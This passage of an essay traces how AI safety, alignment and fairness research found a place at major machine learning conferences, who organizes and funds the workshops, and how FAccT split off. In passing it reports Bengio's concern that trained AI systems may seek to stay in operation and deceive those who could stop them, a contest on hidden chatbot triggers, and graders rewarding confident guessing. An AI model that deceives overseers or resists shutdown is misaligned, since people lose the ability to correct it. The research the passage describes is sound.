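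Mitchell Gordon taught the third part, on pluralistic and collective alignment. Gordon's earlier research on "jury learning" illustrates the problem. Suppose a comment offends 90% of a minority group and 20% of everyone else. If the minority makes up a tenth of the raters, only 27% of all raters object, and a filter that follows the majority leaves the comment up. On a jury drawn half from the minority, 55% object and the filter removes it. Any such filter depends on a choice about whose ratings count, and the software can be designed to let a person make that choice openly.

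The fourth part, by Adam Kalai of OpenAI, was on evaluation and oversight. That September, Kalai and three colleagues had argued that chatbots state falsehoods partly because of how people grade them. A model that is 20% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. If graders deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.6 points on average, so admitting ignorance would score higher.

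Yoshua Bengio then presented "A Safety Argument for the Scientist AI", under the heading of safety and extreme risks. Bengio and colleagues had proposed the Scientist AI earlier that year in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They worry that training a system to imitate people or maximize rewards can give it goals of its own, including staying in operation and deceiving whoever might stop it. A very capable agent with such goals might be impossible to control. They would instead build a system without goals or plans that explains the world and answers questions about it. It would treat a sentence in its training data as something a person had a reason to write, true or not, and would not learn to talk like that person.

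Such a system could also guard an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance of harm across all the theories that fit the evidence:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) × P(theory | data)

If one theory has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% risk from an action, while a rival theory has a 10% probability and implies a 20% risk, the total risk is 0.09% + 2% = 2.09%. With a limit of 1%, the guard blocks the action, but a system that used only the more probable theory would have allowed it.

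There are serious difficulties. No computer can consider every theory, so a real system would have to approximate the sum and might leave out the theory that mattered. Anyone could also turn a good question-answerer into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it. And companies want agents because customers pay for the work agents do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, opened the plenary talks the next morning by saying "We need agents that learn continually", according to NeurIPS (2025).

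Three years earlier, the organizers of the ML Safety Workshop had offered prizes to get authors to write about extreme risks. This tutorial covered such risks as an ordinary topic alongside preference data and evaluation, so people who came for the other topics would have heard about them too.

### Zeynep Tufekci on the wrong fears, 2025

The day after Bengio's talk, the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tufekci told the whole conference that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from nearer dangers. In the abstract that NeurIPS quotes, Tufekci warns of "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence", which could cause chaos long before anything smarter arrives, if it ever does. Tufekci argues that generative AI matters because it makes things that were already possible cheap, fast and available on a large scale, and societies rely on some of those things being expensive.

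Tufekci thinks existing systems can undermine many kinds of proof, including proof of accuracy, sincerity and even of being human. For example, a letter of application used to take an hour to write, so an employer who received one learned that the applicant cared enough to spend the hour. Once software can write an equally good letter in seconds, the employer gets a thousand of them and can no longer use them to judge who cares. This can happen even if the system has no bad goals and works as intended.

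This argument is convincing about present harm. Alignment research as Bengio or Schulman described it would do little to prevent that harm, since the software does what its user wants. The argument is weaker as a reason to stop thinking about superintelligence. A danger isn't smaller because another one comes first, and a society that can no longer tell true evidence from false would be worse at dealing with both.

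### The record and the count

The table lists the talks and tutorials described above whose main subject was safety, alignment, robustness, fairness or harm from AI, along with those from 2026. It is incomplete for the years before 2025.

| Conference | Plenary talks | Tutorials |
|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | Crawford | – |
| NeurIPS 2018 | – | Kolter and Madry |
| ICLR 2019 | Goodfellow; Dwork | – |
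| ICML 2023 | Schulman | – |
| ICLR 2025 | Song; Kolter | – |
| ICML 2025 | Dragan; Kreuter | – |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Tufekci | Shen, Gordon, Kalai and Bengio |
| ICML 2026 | Rieser; Narayanan | Roth and Collina; unlearning |

Tufekci's was the only safety talk among the six plenaries at NeurIPS 2025 (17%). There were none among the six at ICLR 2026 and two among the six at ICML 2026 (33%). The share of safety talks is not available for 2015–2024, or for ICLR and ICML in 2025.

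Several talks are hard to classify, and in a programme of six, each one changes the share by 17 percentage points. The ICML figure is based on the speakers' biographies, because ICML (2026) announced the names before the topics. It includes Verena Rieser, who leads work on alignment at Google DeepMind, and Arvind Narayanan, who studies fairness and AI's effects on society. Pascale Fung's biography mentions ethical AI among several other interests, and including her would raise the share to half. In her abstract for ICLR (2026), Maja Matarić distinguishes what people want from machines, what they need and what they get, which is close to the alignment problem, but her talk is about robots that help people. Percy Liang, who had helped organize the first reliability workshop, spoke about developing large models in the open.

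Counting talks by label would also produce errors. ICML's 2026 programme lists *Beyond Foundation Models*, which has alignment and bias in its full title, as an "invited talk", but Hyunjung Shim gave it at a symposium for women in machine learning, not to the whole conference.

The NeurIPS 2026 speakers will be divided among three cities, so no talk will have the whole conference as its live audience. The themes in NeurIPS's preview include AI's ethical and social impact, and explainability in Paris, but not safety or alignment. Alignment does appear in the call for proposals for a day of introductory teaching in Sydney on 7 December, which lists "training and alignment techniques", new architectures and evaluation methods among the kinds of ideas that might underlie many recent papers. Alignment in this sense is a standard step in building a chatbot, and someone could teach it well without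 mentioning safety.

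## 2014–2026: from workshop to separate conference

Kate Crawford gave a keynote on bias at NIPS in December 2017. Less than three months later, researchers who studied the subject held their own conference, which had grown out of a NIPS workshop. Alignment researchers have not made a similar move on a comparable scale, so fairness is the best case for judging what a subject gains and loses by leaving the major machine learning conferences.

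### Fairness at NIPS

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas ran the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. They were responding to a White House review of big data, which warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended it and called for technical experts to help. In the workshop abstract, they asked which mathematical definitions of fairness made sense and how to remove discriminatory bias while keeping a classifier accurate. At the same conference's banquet, a few researchers discussed Bostrom's warnings.

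Cathy O'Neil, who was writing a book about harmful algorithms and sat on the closing panel, described the workshop in a blog post, *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (mathbabe, 2014). Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta had created fake web users who differed only in their stated sex, and found that Google showed the male users far more ads for coaching for jobs paying over $200,000. They could not tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible. Sorelle Friedler presented a way to correct biased scores by ranking people only within their own group, so that the tenth-best of 100 women is treated the same as the tenth-best of 100 men. O'Neil called this essentially affirmative action and considered that a point in its favour.

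Hardt's best-known answer to the question about definitions appeared in the NIPS main track in 2016. With Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, Hardt proposed "equality of opportunity", which for a bank loan means:

P(approved | would repay, group A) = P(approved | would repay, group B)

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and 60 in group A and 30 in group B would repay. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would approve those 90 people and satisfy the rule. If the bank instead had to approve the same share of each group, it would make at least 30 mistakes among the 200 applicants. For example, by approving 45 from each, it would turn away 15 people in group A who would have repaid and lend to 15 in group B who would not.

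A computer scientist can calculate such costs but has no special knowledge of why fewer people in group B would repay or which rule the law requires.

### The first conference

The Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency opened at New York University's law school on 23 February 2018, with Barocas as general chair. *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* (Benthall, 2018) explains that the asterisk in the conference's abbreviation, FAT\*, is a programmer's wildcard, showing that the conference ranged beyond machine learning. World Science Festival's biography *Solon Barocas* says the aim was to tackle these issues "across computer science". The organizers' press release, on the website of ACM FAccT (the conference's current name), adds law, public policy and the social sciences. It also names workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency as forerunners,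 so the new conference brought together several small communities as well as the one from NIPS. None of these statements gives dissatisfaction with NIPS as a reason for starting a separate conference.

Publication was probably another reason for holding a separate conference. The organizers invited authors to expand short workshop papers into full ones, which the conference would publish. danah boyd, a social scientist who co-chaired the track for law, policy and social science, said when announcing the conference that authors could also choose a non-archival option, because scholars in those fields often want to submit the same paper to a journal.

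The conference sold out with 450 attendees and accepted 25% of submissions, according to the call for papers for its second edition. Its proceedings, *Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency* (Friedler and Wilson, eds., 2018), contain 17 papers, which implies about 68 submissions. "Gender Shades", by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, showed that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In 2014, Datta and Tschantz had left open the question of responsibility for discrimination in advertising, which required legal expertise. They returned to the subject at the conference with co-authors including the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan.

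The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019. It changed its name to ACM FAccT after the 2020 meeting to support "greater inclusion", according to the conference. The table combines figures from a message by Veale (2019) in *ACM FAT\* 2020* and from ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) and *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026). The numbers of submissions for 2018 and acceptances for 2024 are calculated from the published rates.

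| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 68 | 17 | 25% |
| 2020 | almost 300 | – | – |
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33.0% |

Submissions to FAccT, the separate conference to which fairness researchers moved, grew by a factor of about 2.7 between 2020 and 2025, compared with 2.3 for the NeurIPS main track. FAccT is still small, though, and ICML received 25 times as many submissions in 2026.

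### What separation gained

Once the conference was independent, its organizers could change who judged the papers. For 2020, ACM FAccT appointed separate selection committees for computer science, law, and the social sciences and humanities. One attendee, writing in Trinity College Dublin's *Ponderings from FAT 2020* (2020), had expected mostly computer scientists but found lawyers, ethicists, disability advocates and development agencies well represented among both speakers and attendees.

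In *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), the most detailed study of the early conference, Laufer, Jain and colleagues classified 224 papers from 2018 to 2021. They found that 61% were broadly technical and 30% came from the humanities, social sciences or arts, and that legal, social-scientific and ethical work had increased over the four years. They also surveyed authors, reviewers and organizers, who gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to other disciplines.

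The same people were less happy with the peer review. They gave an average rating of 3.11 for how the mixture of disciplines had affected its quality. Several wanted separate pools of reviewers for each field, while another respondent thought this would divide the fields that the conference was supposed to bring together. Both views are reasonable, since a lawyer may not notice a faulty proof, and if only computer scientists review a paper on hiring software, they may not notice that the practice it recommends is illegal.

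In 2026, FAccT's chairs also adopted a practice from journals, letting reviewers ask authors to revise a paper and resubmit it within about three and a half weeks. The chairs accepted 109 papers outright and asked for revisions to 304, of which they eventually accepted 216 (71%). Two-thirds of the programme therefore consisted of papers that had first been sent back for revision. The chairs report that many improved significantly, and partly credit the new process for the higher acceptance rate. At the big machine learning conferences, authors whose papers are rejected usually have to submit them elsewhere and go through review again.

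Few authors now use the non-archival option that boyd advertised. In Laufer and colleagues' study, 38 papers (17%) were extended abstracts without a full paper in the proceedings. In 2025, only 11 (5%) of the 217 papers that remained in the programme appeared as abstracts. Perhaps lawyers and sociologists have come to value a FAccT publication, or perhaps the authors who most need journal articles have stopped coming.

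### What it cost

In its strategic plan, ACM FAccT (2019) listed "Avoid being an island" as one of eight goals, and hoped to keep the rest of computer science engaged with its work. One of Laufer and colleagues' respondents worried that the conference would instead draw people interested in values away "from the main body of the technical community". That would harm NeurIPS as well as FAccT, because the people most likely to raise ethical objections at NeurIPS would be at another meeting.

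Judging by its early papers, FAccT stayed in touch with machine learning. Respondents even complained that it paid too much attention to the field, and one could not recall a FAccT paper on anything else. Researchers also kept their old habit of reusing the same datasets. Of 75 papers that used a ready-made dataset, 14 used the same collection of census records on income and 13 used COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants. NeurIPS set up its Datasets and Benchmarks track in 2021 partly to discourage such repetition.

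Laufer and colleagues also mapped citations among FAccT papers and the papers directly connected to them. The most-cited paper in the cluster on fairness and machine learning was Hardt's NIPS 2016 paper, and the leading paper on bias in word embeddings (numerical representations of words) came from the same conference. Both appeared before the split, so they show that the two fields had a common origin but provide little evidence of how much the fields exchanged ideas afterwards.

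By 2026, only 32 of FAccT's 325 accepted papers (10%) listed "system development and deployment" as their main area, while 115 listed evaluation. The 10% understates how much of the programme would interest people who build models, since they can also learn from evaluations. But it does suggest that FAccT is now mainly a place to study systems that other people have built.

The survey also shows signs of an enclave. Of the 54 respondents who described their politics, two-thirds chose "liberal" and none chose "conservative" or "libertarian". One respondent reported hearing people speak of engineers with "true disdain". Laufer and colleagues contacted 918 people but received only 60 replies, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Still, a conference can bring together a dozen disciplines and attract people who mostly agree. Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), who asked participants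 to propose and vote on statements about FAccT's future, describe "a niche in which critical scholars are free to voice their concerns". Critics may need such a niche to speak freely, but the engineers they criticize are less likely to attend.

Some FAccT members see the involvement of technology companies as a bigger problem than the conference's isolation. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that sponsorship and company researchers help firms look ethical and crowd out the people their systems harm. Their main example is a 2021 paper auditing the hiring software of a company called Pymetrics. The company helped fund the audit and set the criteria, and four of the eight authors worked there. FAccT does not let sponsors influence the programme or let reviewers judge papers by colleagues, but neither rule would have prevented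 this conflict of interest, which was among the authors. Technology company employees are also FAccT's most direct connection to the people who build models, so banning them would make the conference more independent but also more isolated.

The departure of fairness researchers was only partial and did not remove the subject from NeurIPS or ICML. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) counts several dozen workshops on fairness and ethics at major computer science conferences, and Hardt gave a tutorial at one of them, NeurIPS's *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability* (2020). Crawford's successors as main-stage speakers, such as Kreuter and Tufekci, spoke years after FAccT began. It is impossible to know whether fairness research would have influenced model builders more if its researchers had stayed.

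### Conferences for safety

Three newer conferences are mainly about the safety or security of AI. FAccT is included in the table for comparison.

| Conference | Organizers | Size | Archival papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | volunteer committees, under ACM | 985 submissions and 325 accepted papers in 2026 | yes, with a non-archival option |
| Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) | volunteer committees, under IEEE, an engineering society | – | yes |
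| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) | the association | over 650 pages of proceedings in 2026 | yes |
| Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) | Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | up to 300 people in person in 2026 | no, talks and posters |

SaTML, which began in 2023, is the closest to the technical work at NeurIPS. Nicolas Papernot, who helped start it, had organized the 2018 NeurIPS workshop on security with Florian Tramèr and others. Tramèr then helped run a contest at SaTML 2024 on finding hidden triggers in chatbots, a problem similar to those in the NeurIPS trojan competitions. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) records 12 valid entries and $7,000 in prizes. The prizewinners included Maksym Andriushchenko, who had spoken at the 2019 ICML workshop on uncertainty. SaTML therefore gives these researchers another place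 to publish without taking them away from the larger conferences. Its name refers to security and trustworthiness, so an alignment paper that doesn't involve an attacker may fit less well.

IASEAI, which Stuart Russell helped found, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It is the most direct attempt to put safety and ethics researchers in one venue. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a paper from the second conference, reports that over 80% of research collaborations stay within one group or the other, and recommends shared venues as part of the remedy. The paper starts on page 650 of the proceedings, which AAAI published. If the papers before it average 12 pages, there are more than 50 of them, roughly three times as many as at the first FAT*.

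TAIS is more like a large public workshop. It met in Tokyo in its early years and in Oxford on 14 May 2026, for one day. According to *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026* (Technical AI Safety Conference, 2026), entry was free and first come, first served, with no limit on online attendance. Victoria Krakovna and Fazl Barez, who had both organized safety workshops at the big conferences, gave talks, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, argued that these models "are not the way to alignment". Talks also covered AI regulation in the US, China and the EU. Since TAIS has no proceedings, a speaker can present the same work at NeurIPS, whose paper deadline was eight days before the Oxford event.

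### Should alignment have a flagship?

Alignment researchers have mostly kept sending their papers to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for good reasons. The simplest is career advancement, since hiring committees already know how to value a NeurIPS paper, while an equally good paper at a new conference needs explaining. Senior researchers could be the first to publish at a new conference with little risk to their careers, but most of their co-authors are students who still need to find jobs.

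Alignment researchers have less need to leave the big machine learning conferences than the founders of FAT* did. Fairness researchers wanted to include lawyers and sociologists, who rarely attended NIPS and could not use a NIPS paper. Most alignment research involves training or testing neural networks, and the big conferences have far more qualified reviewers for that than any specialist venue could recruit. The people who would have to adopt a new alignment method also attend these conferences. Since 2021, new tracks have accepted safety tests and arguments without experiments, and invited researchers can speak privately at the Alignment Workshops.

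The first argument for a flagship conference is that workshops must compete for a place each year and cannot give authors an archival publication. Theoretical work on systems that do not exist yet is also hard to place in the main track if reviewers expect an experiment, and a specialist conference could set its own standard for judging it. It could also adopt FAccT's revise-and-resubmit process, which would suit papers whose reviewers disagree about the basic concepts.

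Finding enough reviewers would be difficult but possible. FAccT needed nearly 2,800 reviews in 2026 and had 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, fewer than its chairs had hoped. A conference half that size would need about 320 reviewers, and a single ICML workshop on trustworthy AI recruited 237 this year. But many of those reviewers would already be reviewing for NeurIPS and ICML, which would then have fewer people who could judge a safety paper.

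FAccT's experience suggests that a flagship conference would help AI governance researchers most. They work with lawyers and policy analysts, for whom a NeurIPS paper has little value, and they would benefit from the kind of mixed reviewing that fairness researchers built. FAccT is open to some of this work, but its strategic plan, which it still lists among its guiding documents, requires problems to be realistic in the near term and rules out "purely hypothetical" ones. In 2019, this rule would have excluded most research on AI systems capable of deceiving their developers. Much of that research would now qualify, because researchers can test for such behaviour in models that companies already sell.

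## 2015–2026: who organizes and who pays

FAccT's members have argued for years about how much influence technology companies should have over research that criticizes them. The same question applies to safety workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which also get money from a few philanthropic funders worried about existential risk.

### Who organizes

The table sorts the organizers of eight workshops by employer at the time and adds one event hosted by a government body. Each person counts once per workshop. The "university" category includes doctoral students, postdocs and staff of academic institutes such as Toronto's Vector Institute. If someone had two jobs, the table counts only the one listed first on the workshop's site. Some programmes give only names, so the employers of those organizers come from what is known of their careers.

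| Workshop | University | Company | Nonprofit | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML 2016 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NIPS 2016 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS 2017 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| ML Safety Workshop, NeurIPS 2022 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mechanistic Interpretability, ICML 2024 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
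| Mechanistic Interpretability, NeurIPS 2025 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Trustworthy AI for Good, ICML 2026 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Evaluating AI in Practice, San Diego 2025 | – | – | – | host |

Universities account for 46 of the 64 places (72%). Eight of the ten company places went to people at Google or its subsidiary DeepMind, and nobody in the table worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. Two of the professors also had posts at Google, and counting them as company staff would raise the companies' share from 16% to 19%. Eight workshops are a small sample, and the 2026 team has a large effect on the totals. ICML lists 16 organizers for it, twice the limit for a proposal that year, so some of them probably joined later.

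The government event took place on 8 December 2025, the day after the NeurIPS workshops ended. The UK's AI Security Institute hosted it with the EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies AI evaluation, and named no individual organizers. Attendees had to register separately.

Fifty people filled the 64 places on the organizing teams. Jacob Steinhardt was on four of the teams, first as a doctoral student at Stanford and finally as a professor at Berkeley. Adrian Weller was on three, and also helped run the 2015 symposium and several early interpretability workshops. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, David Duvenaud, Percy Liang and Victoria Krakovna were each on two. Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Neel Nanda and Kayo Yin organized both interpretability workshops. Nobody from the first five teams helped organize any of the last three workshops, so no single small group has run safety workshops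 for the whole decade. But the newer organizers had less direct experience of what the earlier workshops tried.

### Why people do it

Organizers work for months without pay. A request on the funding site Manifund for a workshop at CVPR, a computer vision conference, gives some idea of how they benefit. Nanda, who recommended that the team apply, wrote that workshops at top conferences help people start collaborations and "introduce junior people to senior people". For a doctoral student, these introductions are probably the main benefit, since an organizer has a good reason to write to a famous researcher. According to the application, four of the junior organizers had run workshops before, so organizing one workshop helps a student get the chance to organize another.

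A professor who organizes a workshop gains some influence over what counts as good work in a young subfield and can give students experience. Seven of the 16 organizers of Trustworthy AI for Good were at Toronto or Michigan, which suggests that professors recruited people from their own groups.

Company researchers may have different reasons for organizing workshops. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through research papers for unflattering implications before release. An organizer who cannot publish freely can still help choose what others discuss in public. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, also called the workshop a good chance for "field building".

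Nonprofits can use workshops to find recruits and become better known. NeurIPS lists 12 organizers for the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, and the workshop's own site lists two more, including the London director of MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to safety research. MATS has little need for the publicity, since its applications have risen about twentyfold in three years. The AI Security Institute advertised times when visitors could meet its team at its NeurIPS booth.

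Organizers also decide who can attend some of the social events around a workshop. The 2024 interpretability workshop was open to anyone with a workshop ticket, but according to ICML (2024), people had to apply for an invitation to the evening social afterwards.

### What the money paid for

The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the 2015 symposium, and one of its staff, Richard Mallah, helped the official organizers set it up. *NIPS Symposium 2015* (Conn, 2015) mentions a plan to invite the institute's grantees, among others, to contribute posters. The next year CSER co-sponsored the reliability workshop in Barcelona because it thought regular workshops would "embed safety in the wider field". Neither organization published how much it contributed.

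Later grants and prizes are easier to compare.

| Year | Payer | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $6,771 | NIPS workshop on computer security |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $3,500 | best-paper awards at an ICLR workshop on trustworthy machine learning |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $370 | ICML workshop on participatory approaches, held online |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $3,000 | ICLR workshop on security and safety |
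| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $12,545 | ICML workshop on technical AI governance |
| 2025 | Schmidt Sciences | $250,000 | SafeBench prizes for safety benchmarks |
| 2026 | Cooperative AI Foundation | not published | a paper prize and travel at Trustworthy AI for Good |

Open Philanthropy sent the 2017 grant to Stanford, where Steinhardt, one of the workshop's organizers, was a student. The two ICLR grants went to the conference itself, one for awards and the other, as Open Philanthropy put it, to bring together experts in machine learning, computer security and AI safety. Open Philanthropy's smallest grant went to Smitha Milli, who had presented a poster at the Barcelona workshop. The largest of the five grants, recorded in Good Ventures' *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* (2025), went to ICML.

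The five grants add up to $26,186. Open Philanthropy spent more than six times as much on the invitation-only Alignment Workshop in New Orleans, so little of its event funding went to the open workshops in the table. Such grants seem mainly to improve workshops that would run without them. Nanda wrote that the CVPR workshop would "happen regardless", and offered some money for extras such as dinners for speakers, organizers and "other notable people".

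Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Wendy Schmidt and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded the SafeBench competition, and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran it. The competition drew nearly 100 submissions and had eight winners, according to CAIS's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*. Three prizes were worth $50,000 each (*USD250K in Prizes SafeBench Competition Announcement* (2024)), leaving an average of $20,000 for the other five. By comparison, the first prize at the 2024 interpretability workshop was $1,000.

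AgentDojo, the test of agents under attack, won one of the $50,000 prizes, according to Invariant Labs' *AgentDojo wins competition*. Its creators had already presented it at NeurIPS 2024 when SafeBench's judges announced their choice. The competition had opened in March 2024, though, and the prospect of a prize may have encouraged some teams to build a safety benchmark.

Companies sponsor whole conferences as well as workshops. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) found that at least two large technology companies had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS every year since 2015, and more than five in the most recent years. Facebook was the only sponsor of a workshop called "Responsible and Reproducible AI". In 2026 the organizers of Trustworthy AI for Good were still looking for sponsors and offered them "PR benefits".

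### Do funders decide what counts as safety?

Abdalla and Abdalla compare this sponsorship with the tobacco industry's support for medical research. The industry set up a council to fund independent scientists, and by 1986 the council reported having spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The industry could therefore benefit without anyone falsifying a result, because the funding kept scientists working on other subjects. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that the incentives distort research whatever technology companies intend, and they do not accuse the companies of planning this.

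One study covers the past and present employers of everyone who organized a NeurIPS workshop on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019. All but one of the workshops had at least one organizer with a current or recent connection to a large technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in financial services, whose organizers included the heads of AI at four big banks.

A workshop counts here if even one organizer works for a company, and a large team is likely to include one, so the count is weak evidence of company control. Google employees held one in eight of the organizer places in the table above. If organizers were drawn at random from a pool with that proportion, about two in three teams of eight would include at least one Google employee (1 − 0.875⁸ ≈ 0.66). Counting former employees raises the figure. Four of the eight safety workshops had a current Google employee on the team,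 but Google employees made up half or more of the team only at Safe Machine Learning.

Fairly good evidence supports the usual reply that sponsors do not choose the workshops and that volunteers review the papers. At ICML in 2026, Neu and Paquette made every selection themselves, and the conference requires only that a workshop's subject be "relevant to a significant fraction of the ICML community" (ICML). Open Philanthropy awarded the 2025 governance grant in June, a month before the workshop, and ICML had almost certainly accepted the workshop by then. Only eight of the 237 volunteer reviewers for Trustworthy AI for Good were also among its organizers. For the December 2025 interpretability workshop, Neel Nanda (2025), in *Call for Papers Open!*, invited any reader of the workshop's mailing list to volunteer as a reviewer.

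Abdalla and Abdalla answer that medicine also had peer review, and public health researchers did not consider it a solution to the influence of tobacco money. They are right about the limits of review, because reviewers can reject a bad paper on interpretability but never see the papers on other subjects that nobody had the money or permission to write.

Funders probably have most of their influence at this earlier stage. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. The governance workshop's $12,545 is about 0.006% of that. A workshop grant pays for one day, while a fellowship or salary supports years of research that may later be submitted to a workshop. OpenAI's publicity review also takes effect early, and the former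 employee told Transformer that it "shapes what projects people are even willing to take on".

Some funders openly want to change what people study. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* lists prize competitions as one of four practices that sustain the safety community, along with online forums and career advice, forecasting, and research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's prize was only for papers on cooperative AI, as was its travel money, one of two kinds of support it offered in 2026. An author whose paper could fit several of the workshop's themes had a financial reason to choose cooperative AI. Other travel money was available to under-represented groups, and the organizers still accepted papers on subjects such as disinformation and government use of AI.

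Even a larger grant may not change what researchers work on. Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 towards the BASALT contest in Minecraft, hoping to "spur more interest in learning from human feedback", according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MineRL BASALT Competition*. The top teams in the contest's first year did not use live feedback.

Interpretability is the most disputed case. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, has attributed the surge of interest in the mechanistic approach to "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at both workshops in the table, but neither had an organizer from the company. The effect of money would be hard to separate from that of Olah's research, which many people found exciting. The grantmakers also supported other views, including Hendrycks's. Open Philanthropy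 helped fund his doctorate, as he acknowledges in *ML Safety*, and later recommended $1,433,000 for CAIS, partly for competition prizes (Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*).

Whether any of this narrows AI safety as a subject depends on how AI safety is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition that counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find that safety researchers and organizations often talk in ways that conflict with it. The small workshop grants fit this broad definition well. Open Philanthropy classed all five under risks from advanced AI, although one workshop was about computer security and another about giving people a say in the design of machine learning systems.

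Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf go further, writing that what computer scientists can publish in mainstream venues appears "constrained by the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" (quoted by Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). But the conferences have published and hosted a good deal that industrialists would dislike. ICML accepted the position paper asking companies not to sue people who test their systems, and a NeurIPS workshop held a panel on whether to keep building more capable models. Claims of constraints on company employees are more credible, because people who have worked under those constraints describe them.

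Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough, and recommend "sequestration", ending or severely limiting researchers' ties to industry. If conferences had barred employees of large technology companies from organizing workshops, Safe Machine Learning would have lost half of its organizers, including Krakovna, who recorded what happened there. The rule would not have affected the grants and fellowships that help determine who has time to write a safety paper.

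## 2019–2026: what became of the papers, and how far the communities mixed

Few safety workshops formally publish their papers, so authors decide what to do with them afterwards. *What is the relationship between conference and workshop papers?*, a web page by a researcher in machine learning privacy and security, describes three common paths. Most often, authors present early work at a workshop and later submit a full version to a conference. This can take years, and one of the researcher's workshop papers from 2020 still had no full version online. Other papers stop at the workshop because someone else publishes the idea first or because conference reviewers keep rejecting them. The researcher's team left one paper at that stage when ChatGPT came out, because it would have needed more experiments to interest a conference. Authors also bring short versions of finished conference papers to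 workshops, to reach specialists or to have a reason to travel.

### How often authors follow up

Nobody seems to have measured how common each path is at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The closest study comes from research on how people use computers. In *Tracking the follow-up of work in progress papers*, Mubin, Arsalan and Al Mahmud (2017) examined 546 short papers from the 2010 and 2011 editions of two conferences. The organizers had invited unfinished work so that authors could get comments and develop it. The researchers looked for later publications that cited the original and shared at least one author with it. They found none for 243 of the papers (45%).

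The true rate of follow-up could be higher or lower than this suggests. Mubin and colleagues searched by hand for successors to 75 of the uncited papers and found 21 that the citation count had missed. But authors often cited their own earlier papers only as background. In a sample of 131 such citations, 60 came from work that extended the original.

For comparison, Mubin and colleagues cite an earlier study of full computer science papers, which found no follow-up for 44% of conference papers and 51% of journal articles. A workshop whose authors drop half of their projects is therefore not unusual.

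*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) provides a baseline for machine learning by tracking the 1,264 papers that NIPS rejected in 2014. A search found 680 of them, 427 published in other venues and the rest only as online drafts. At least 34% of the rejected papers were therefore published elsewhere, or as many as 80% if every paper the search missed was also published. If a third of a workshop's papers were later published, that rate would be no higher than the rate for papers the main track rejected.

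A publication count also does not measure influence. In natural language processing, where many workshops do publish proceedings, *The State of NLP Literature* (2019) reports that workshop papers are cited somewhat more often, on average, than papers at conferences below the top tier.

A proper study of safety workshops would be feasible. *The Best Rejected Papers* describes linking submissions on OpenReview, a website that conferences use to manage peer review, to a database of publications and citations. Zamzmi and colleagues require every NeurIPS 2026 workshop that takes papers to use OpenReview, so in a few years someone could track what became of the papers from all those workshops.

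### Twelve papers

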